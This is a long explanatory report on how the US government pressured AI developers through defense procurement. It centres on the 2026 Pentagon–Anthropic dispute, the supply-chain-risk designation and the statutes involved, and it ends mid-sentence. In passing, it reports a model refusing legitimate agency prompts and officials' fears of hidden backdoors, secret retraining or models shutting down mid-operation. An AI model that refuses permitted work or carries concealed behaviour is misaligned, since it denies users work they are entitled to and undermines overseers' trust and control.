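# Government leverage over AI developers through defense contracts and procurement

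## What do governments buy from AI developers, and how can a buyer apply pressure?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) much as they buy other software, through contracts with private companies that sell similar products to other customers. This buying, done under the government's own contract rules, is called procurement. It gives a government influence without passing a law, because a large customer can choose another supplier, insist on different terms, or tell its other suppliers which companies to avoid. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

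Nearly all the public evidence comes from the United States, and most of it concerns the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. "The Pentagon" here refers to the department under either name. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two limits the company had placed on military use of Claude. The lawsuits that followed made public many contract details that would otherwise have stayed private.

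The Pentagon mostly buys access to general-purpose language models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the uses of Claude. Much of the demand is for more routine work. In *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who describes the vast majority of military work as unclassified and document-heavy, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Developers also sell engineering help. In July 2025, Anthropic agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon and fine-tune them (train them further) on the department's data.

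### How a model reaches a defense user

Several companies usually stand between the developer that trains a model and the government analyst who uses it. A cloud company runs the model on government-approved servers. A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the government, builds the model into its own software, and the developer takes part as a subcontractor or supplier.

Claude reached classified work through two other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data company with a large defense business, announced that intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Palantir's system ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Palantir and AWS both held Impact Level 6 accreditation, which few companies have and which covers information classified up to Secret.

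The Pentagon's impact levels rank cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they are allowed to hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified government information. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, the Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Pentagon, evaluates and authorizes these services. The impact levels build on FedRAMP, the federal government's security framework for cloud products, which Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes as the minimum baseline for every Pentagon cloud service.

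The developer also needs approval. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon, gives the fullest account. A defense agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 authorizations. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model Anthropic supplies before anyone may use it in operations.

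The government can therefore stop a supplier at many points. It can withhold a clearance, decline to authorize a service, or tell a prime contractor to remove a model from its product. After the break with Anthropic, State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor. But slow approvals make a supplier hard to replace. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, cited press reports in describing Claude as the only frontier model then on the Pentagon's classified systems. This is a litigant's account, but it is consistent with the six months the government allowed itself to phase Claude out.

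Companies differ in how much of the chain they own. When the Pentagon chose Gemini for its new AI platform, Google supplied both the model and the authorized cloud (Google Cloud, 2025). OpenAI relies on other companies' clouds. It changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds, and then partnered with AWS, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

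### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon began contracting directly with frontier developers in the summer of 2025, starting with OpenAI in June. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions.

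The OpenAI and Anthropic awards were prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding but flexible agreements for funding research and prototypes, exempt from some of the rules that govern ordinary contracts.

The well-known $200 million figure is a spending ceiling, and most of it was an option to spend rather than a commitment. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the outset. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012* still listed a total of about $2.0 million on March 31, 2026, nine months into the agreement. For Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same opening commitment, $1,999,998, as of August 2025. Other contracts may have paid these companies more, and the Pentagon has since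 signed further deals, with seven companies according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work*.

Even the full $200 million ceiling was only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. All four awards together were a fraction of what the companies were getting from civilian sources, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

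The larger sums went to a prime contractor, Palantir, which runs the Maven Smart System, a military platform that grew out of a 2017 program to bring AI to combat forces. HigherGov records a ceiling of $1.275 billion for that work and about $329 million committed by the government. The committed amount is more than 160 times the opening commitment to Anthropic. Claude was one of the tools inside Maven, according to another Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, so some of this money may have reached Anthropic indirectly.

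In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a second route, GenAI.mil, a platform meant for its whole workforce. The War Department (2025) launched it with Gemini as its first model and certified it for Impact Level 5. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. The Pentagon was then adding ChatGPT and Grok, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Claude was absent. The dispute grew out of the negotiation over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which began in the fall of 2025.

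Civilian agencies buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. In August 2025, GSA (2025) arranged for all three branches of government to use Claude for up to a year at $1 per agency. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI had struck a similar deal a week earlier. These prices bring in negligible revenue, so the companies presumably wanted a foothold that would lead to paid use later, as the next round of deals suggests. Under an OpenAI agreement due to start on October 1, 2026, GSA obtained a 50 percent discount for 27 months, but agencies will pay for what they use, with no commitment to spend anything.

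The government had little leverage from the money it was already paying under these agreements. Future sales mattered more. Reputation did too, since large companies often treat sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. Many of a developer's private customers are also government contractors, who have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

### What a usage restriction can and cannot do

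A usage restriction is a contract term that a developer uses to forbid certain uses of its model. These terms were common in 2025. When OpenAI won its Pentagon award, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow the company's policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons.

Anthropic's restrictions for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. They allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of force without human oversight).

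The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic has delivered a model for use on Pentagon systems, it cannot see users' questions, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring cannot block an answer. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the government then tests. Anthropic made the same point to a federal appeals court in April 2026, when it denied having any "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

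If the Pentagon broke the restriction, Anthropic might never find out. If it did, it could complain, go to court or decline to supply the next model, but it could not stop the use already under way.

A model's training can also lead it to refuse requests that the contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some legitimate prompts, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Claude Gov refuses less. A developer may also negotiate for its own technical safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack". The court's finding therefore describes Claude as the Pentagon used it, and does not show that every limit on every defense model is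 only contractual.

### The levers

A government that wants a developer to change its mind has a range of measures available. In rough order of severity, it can:

1. Award or withhold contracts. The government buys from a rival or leaves its options unused, and even the court that ruled for Anthropic regarded the Pentagon as free to choose its AI vendor.
2. Change the terms. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term into all the Pentagon's AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits, with no further limits set by the developer.
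3. Cancel. The government ends work already in progress, as several agencies did after President Trump told all of them on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology.
4. Exclude the firm from government systems. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that shuts a supplier out of certain systems on national-security grounds, as a subcontractor as well as a direct seller.
5. Press third parties. In a secondary boycott the government tells contractors or suppliers to stop dealing with the real target; Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
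6. Control inputs. Developers need compute, the chips and data-center capacity that train and run their models, and a government can lean on the companies that provide it.

This order is only rough, since a small developer with one large government customer might suffer more from a cancellation than a large one would from a designation. Still, pressing third parties goes further than excluding a firm, because exclusion affects only a developer's government business, while a boycott reaches its private business, which is much larger for these companies. A boycott can also become a way to control a developer's inputs. AWS hosts Claude and serves the military, so an order against "any commercial activity", taken literally, would have covered hosting as well as sales.

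### Pressure and compulsion

A company can legally refuse to comply under any of these measures, though it loses money, customers or supplies, perhaps enough to ruin it. Legal compulsion makes the refusal unlawful. The main American example is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require firms to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. Seizure goes further, because the state takes over the property or the company.

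A supply-chain-risk designation is a form of pressure, though it comes close to compulsion because it has legal force under a statute. It restricts what the government and its contractors may buy, but it does not order the designated company to supply anything.

In practice, officials mix pressure and compulsion. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not accept "all lawful uses", he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The court saw a contradiction, because invoking the Act would imply that the company was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because a threat of compulsion can put pressure on a company without anyone testing whether the law would support it.

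### Three things a company may refuse

A company may refuse to allow a particular use of its model, to release a model, or to do further training. These refusals present a government with quite different problems, but public debate tends to conflate them. The word "pause" adds to the confusion because people use it for both withholding a finished model and not training the next one.

When a company refuses a particular use, the model exists and the government may already be running it, so the dispute is over a contract term. Anthropic's two restrictions were a refusal of this kind. The government's best response is often to use another supplier. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the program behind the Maven Smart System, in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards. Hegseth told Anthropic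 that he had many other suppliers.

A company that refuses to release a model publicly may still give some users access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. A government that mainly wants the model for itself may not object to such an arrangement. If the company withholds the model from the government too, the government can still demand it because it already exists.

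When a company refuses further training, the model the government wants doesn't exist. An "any lawful use" term doesn't help, because it governs what a customer may do with a model and doesn't require the developer to make a better one. The government would have to make the delay so damaging to the company that it chose to resume work, or find a law that let the government order it to. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 did not involve a refusal to train, and Anthropic released two new Claude models that month.

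## What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 as a negotiation over a new platform. About a year later, the Pentagon finished removing Claude from its systems. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events using emails, internal memos and sworn statements that emerged in the lawsuits. The two sides accept most of that chronology but disagree about what the events mean.

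### The talks over GenAI.mil

When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted a term that let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was a change of position, since the restrictions had applied for about two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work.

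Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei discussed with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. According to the district court, they exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The tone was respectful. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

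Michael later testified that at a December 4 meeting, at the start of the talks, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. This idea did lasting damage. The court treated it as an offer of flexibility, while Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond the usage policy, but a defense official would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation.

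On January 9, 2026, while the talks continued, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general policy by issuing a memo that required the "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. The requirement appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memo probably left Michael little room to compromise, since any exception for Anthropic would have contradicted Hegseth's order.

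The argument also became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview on February 12. News reports based on unnamed sources described both sides' positions and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Relations between Anthropic and the White House were already poor. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. This history makes it hard to separate the contract dispute from the political one.

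### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck gave the only detailed account of the meeting, and the Pentagon does not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had tampered with it.

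He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

Two days later the Pentagon made the first of these threats in public. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in a post quoted by the news site Zeale that the department was only asking to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Michael added that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. Fox News reported that the Pentagon also denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement.

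If that was true, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting the two restrictions. Likewise, if the law already forbade the surveillance Anthropic feared, the company would have lost little by dropping its own ban. They disagreed partly because Michael and Amodei meant different things by mass surveillance. Michael was describing something illegal, while Amodei, in his February 26 statement, was describing something he thought was partly legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of any person's life, and can do so for a whole population. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this ability. An "any lawful use" term would therefore have allowed some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

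Amodei argued that today's AI models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight did not exist. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Better technology and oversight could in principle have removed his objection to these weapons, whereas his objection to surveillance depended on the law. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the military tests its own weapons and can decide for itself when a component is ready.

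The two restrictions left most military uses open. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

On February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. But O'Brien (2026) reported that the company had received new contract language and said it was not walking away from the talks. Amodei also promised that if the Pentagon chose another supplier, Anthropic would ensure a smooth handover and keep Claude available on its proposed terms for as long as the military needed it.

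### The posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War. He directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and added, "We don't need it, we don't want it".

In the same post, Trump gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out. He warned Anthropic to be helpful during that time, or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

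Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after the President. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that its true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he announced the ban on commercial activity between Anthropic and anyone who does business with the military. He called the decision final and said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, to allow a transition to "a better and more patriotic service".

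Both men complained that a private company had tried to dictate terms to the military out of ideology. Neither mentioned a technical weakness in Claude. The Pentagon had not yet written the risk analysis it would later rely on.

According to records the district court reviewed, civilian agencies began to act the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude. Over the following week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the agency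 was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In an angry note to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". The Information, a technology news site, published the note on March 4, and Amodei apologized for it the next day. The government later cited the note in court as a reason to distrust him. Officials had completed the formal designation the day before the note became public, so it could not have been a reason for the designation unless they had already seen it, and the court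 found no sign that they had.

### The designation and the Pentagon's case

In a formal decision dated March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is a defense statute that lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is a separate exclusion power that Congress created in 2018. Anthropic received notice on March 4. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not receive the Section 4713 determination itself until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

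The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor, but did not prohibit defense companies from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

The Pentagon took its reasons from a four-page memo that Michael had written on March 2. He argued that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He also said the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or "backdoors", which are concealed ways of controlling it.

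Michael also explained why a contract negotiation had turned into a national security threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, and begun to act in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also said its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract allowed. This last complaint concerned a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that the company had no objection to the use.

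During the lawsuit, the government stopped defending the technical part of the memo. It no longer argued that Anthropic could reach a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It focused instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly train future versions of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments" before delivery. This concern is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect a large model. The court did not have to decide whether testing would catch every hidden change. But the concern applies to every developer, and Anthropic differed from the others only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

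If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter its next model, as that argument held, then signing the "any lawful use" term on February 27 would not have removed it. The district court reached the same conclusion and counted it against the government's claim that it had acted because of Anthropic's contract terms.

The Pentagon had a stronger argument about control. A military that plans around a tool needs to know it will work for every lawful mission, and planning is harder when the supplier decides for itself whether to allow some of them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. Some critics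 of the designation share part of this concern. A Lawfare writer thought Hegseth's and Trump's actions had serious legal problems, but agreed that Claude posed some "concerning vendor reliability issues".

In September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of the argument when it upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. A model trained to refuse some requests could cause such failures without any remote access. But removing Anthropic's two restrictions from the contract would not by itself have changed how Claude responds.

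Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, so both sides agreed that it could have stopped buying Claude. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's conduct justified going further than that.

### "Very close"

In his March 2 memo, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The designation was dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time.

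The district court found the two documents difficult to reconcile. It concluded that the government was negotiating a contract with Anthropic in private while punishing the company in public for its criticism. The government's lawyers argued that if the Pentagon had aimed to punish speech, it would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic spoke out.

Another possibility is that officials were using the designation to get better terms. Hegseth had presented it as a consequence of refusing a contract term, which fits this explanation, but he had also said the decision was final, which does not. Whatever the motive, the Pentagon would hardly have been close to signing a new contract with a supplier it believed might sabotage its weapons. The talks produced no agreement. On March 5 the Pentagon announced that it had formally notified Anthropic of the designation, "effective immediately". Fortune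 (2026) reported that this appeared to end the chance of further negotiation. Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Mythos

The government soon needed Anthropic again, this time for cybersecurity. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, the cybersecurity program for its Mythos model. Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers, and stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials in talks Anthropic described in its evidence as "productive and constructive".

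The district court cited news reports from around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The NSA, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, is part of the Pentagon. According to the Cato Institute, some agencies decided to use the model despite the designation because they considered its cybersecurity protections critical.

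The court asked why the government would work on such projects with a company it regarded as an intolerable risk, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain it. One possible explanation is that officials may distrust a supplier and still want a tool they cannot get elsewhere, especially for finding software flaws, where engineers can check the results. But that would be a reason to decide case by case which uses of Anthropic's models were safe, and the February 27 posts had ruled that out.

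Cooperation on Mythos did not end the conflict. In June the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's models, and Just Security noted speculation that the controls were connected to the designation, though no one has shown that they were. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on September 3 that administration officials did not entirely agree about the company. A top Pentagon official had restated the ban after remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

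### Removing Claude

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days from "all DoW systems and networks" and from the lists it buys technology from. The order also covered the department's contracts with defense companies. The deadline was September 1.

Claude was then in use in the war with Iran, which made a quick removal difficult. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military therefore relied on Claude in combat for weeks after formally declaring Anthropic a risk to its systems.

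The courts did not stop the removal. On March 26 the district court blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders in the two posts, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

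On September 10, nine days after the original deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's best-known use of Claude, had moved months earlier.

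Michael said that the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Vincent's article contains no independent comparison. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build their own AI agents or connect it to their email, so the remark is weak evidence about the replacement models.

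Michael also admitted that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". Even without the dispute, he said, the Pentagon would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its rivals. It now planned to keep several suppliers, which would make it easier to drop any one of them.

On October 5, BBC News reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". This took seven months from the formal designation, though Trump and Hegseth had allowed six.

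Anthropic kept challenging the designation after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and its summary mentions no settlement or new contract with the Pentagon.

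## Which legal powers stand behind the Pentagon's threats?

The Pentagon needed no special power to stop using Claude. It needed more authority to keep Anthropic out of other companies' defense work, and would have needed still more to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Each power comes from a different part of American law and has its own conditions, but the harsher powers do not always have stricter safeguards. For example, the two supply-chain statutes allow officials to exclude a company with less warning than it would usually get before an ordinary ban on contracting.

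### Choosing a supplier and ending a contract

A federal agency decides what it needs and who should supply it. The Supreme Court recognized this freedom in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited when it described the Pentagon's broad authority to choose its contractors. If a developer rejects an "any lawful use" term, the agency can buy from one that accepts it, without having to find that the first developer is dangerous or dishonest.

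The agency does have to follow procurement rules, which normally require it to let companies compete for a contract and to judge their bids by criteria it has announced. A losing bidder can formally challenge the award by filing a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (the auditing arm of Congress) or in the Court of Federal Claims.

Ending a contract is also fairly easy. Most federal contracts contain a clause that lets the government terminate them for its own convenience. The contracting officer sends a written notice, the company stops work, and the government pays for the work already done but not the profit the company expected on the rest. How a prototype agreement such as Anthropic's can be ended depends on the exit terms the two sides wrote into it.

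The Constitution limits this freedom by barring agencies from canceling a contract to punish a company's speech. But that motive is hard to prove when a company has only lost a sale.

The Justice Department, which represented the Pentagon in court, argued that these ordinary powers left a gap because Anthropic could still reach defense systems as a subcontractor. The district court doubted this, since ordinary contracting rules already restrict subcontractors through suspension and debarment.

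### Suspension and debarment

Suspension temporarily bars a company from new federal contracts, usually during an investigation. Debarment lasts longer, generally up to three years. An official in one agency makes the decision, which applies across the executive branch. The usual grounds are fraud, other serious misconduct, or a record of failing to perform contracts. Under the rules, agencies may use both measures to protect the government but not to punish a company.

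The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, says these bans come with "a host of procedural protections". In most cases the company gets notice before it loses anything and can oppose the ban through a formal process. If that fails, it can ask a federal court to review the decision.

Debarment also restricts subcontracts. A contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless the subcontract is for a commercial off-the-shelf item. An ordinary Claude subscription would probably count as off-the-shelf, so Anthropic could have kept selling it to defense contractors even if debarred. Claude Gov, a specialized version, probably would not qualify for the exception.

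The Pentagon did not use debarment, which would have been hard to justify. Refusing a contract term is not misconduct, and Anthropic's government customers had praised its work. Trump's order that agencies never do business with the company again would have had much the same effect, but without a hearing or a time limit. Neither he nor Hegseth cited a statute in their February 27 posts.

### Section 3252: sabotage of national security systems

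Congress created what is now Section 3252 in a defense bill for 2011. It was worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack, and a Senate report described suppliers introducing counterfeit parts or malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The district court noted that the government had never applied the designation to an American company before Anthropic.

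Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use the power. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* currently defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system in order to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work less well.

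The statute does not define "adversary", and much of the argument over Anthropic was about what the word covers. In his March 2 memo, Michael reasoned that Anthropic met the definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". The opposing view relies on the statute's verbs. To sabotage or subvert a system is to damage it from within, normally in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Openness also matters in practice, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or find another supplier. The district court adopted this narrower reading in August.

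The power also applies only to "covered systems", which are national security systems such as those used for intelligence, for the command of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. Federal law generally leaves out routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, logistics and personnel. That exception matters for AI because much of the military's use of language models is office work of this kind. The Secretary can also exclude a supplier of technology bought for inclusion in a covered system if tampering with that technology could endanger the system.

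Before acting, the Secretary must do three things:

1. Consult procurement officials or other relevant officials in the department.
2. Find in writing that national security requires the exclusion, and that no milder step could reasonably reduce the risk.
3. Notify the relevant committees of Congress, with a summary of the risk assessment and a discussion of the milder measures the department considered and why they would not do.

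Congress does not have to approve the decision, and the statute gives the company no right to reply beforehand.

These safeguards were stronger until December 2024. The Secretary needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. The acquisition chief also had to agree to the written finding. Congress replaced the joint recommendation with consultation and dropped the requirement for agreement, but the Pentagon did not update its regulation, which still requires the intelligence under secretary's assessment. For Anthropic, the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.

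After these steps, the Secretary can exclude the company from a procurement for a covered system, refuse to let a contractor hire it as a subcontractor, or direct a contractor to leave it out. He can do these things only in procurements where the selection criteria or the contract already deal with supply-chain risk. The statute does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or order every defense contractor to stop dealing with it.

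A company can challenge its designation in an ordinary federal court. The Secretary may keep the reasons secret if disclosing them would be riskier than withholding them, and the U.S. Code then bars the company from filing a bid protest. The secrecy rule matters less in Anthropic's case, because the government eventually filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

### Section 4713: a broader power with a different court

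Section 4713 comes from the *SECURE Technology Act*, which Congress passed in 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes it as rarely used. It resembles Section 3252 and shares some of its wording, but it covers more agencies, more technology and possibly more kinds of conduct.

The head of any executive agency can use this power, so the Treasury or NASA could exclude a supplier just as the Pentagon could. It applies to "covered articles", which include nearly all information technology, cloud services of every type, and equipment with embedded technology. A payroll system could qualify, as could a contractor's own computers if they process sensitive government information that is unclassified but subject to official controls.

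Section 4713's definition of supply-chain risk refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", the term in Section 3252. Section 4713 also adds the extraction of data to the list of harmful acts and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate", which sounds less hostile than Section 3252's "otherwise subvert".

The reach of these changes is disputed. Anthropic argued that the law was still aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, since "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government did not have to show a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade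 association that supported Anthropic in the case, considers the ruling a threat to ordinary commercial contracts. Its concern is reasonable, because most software comes with license terms that limit what the customer may do. But an agency would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security.

The normal procedure gives the company more protection than Section 3252 does:

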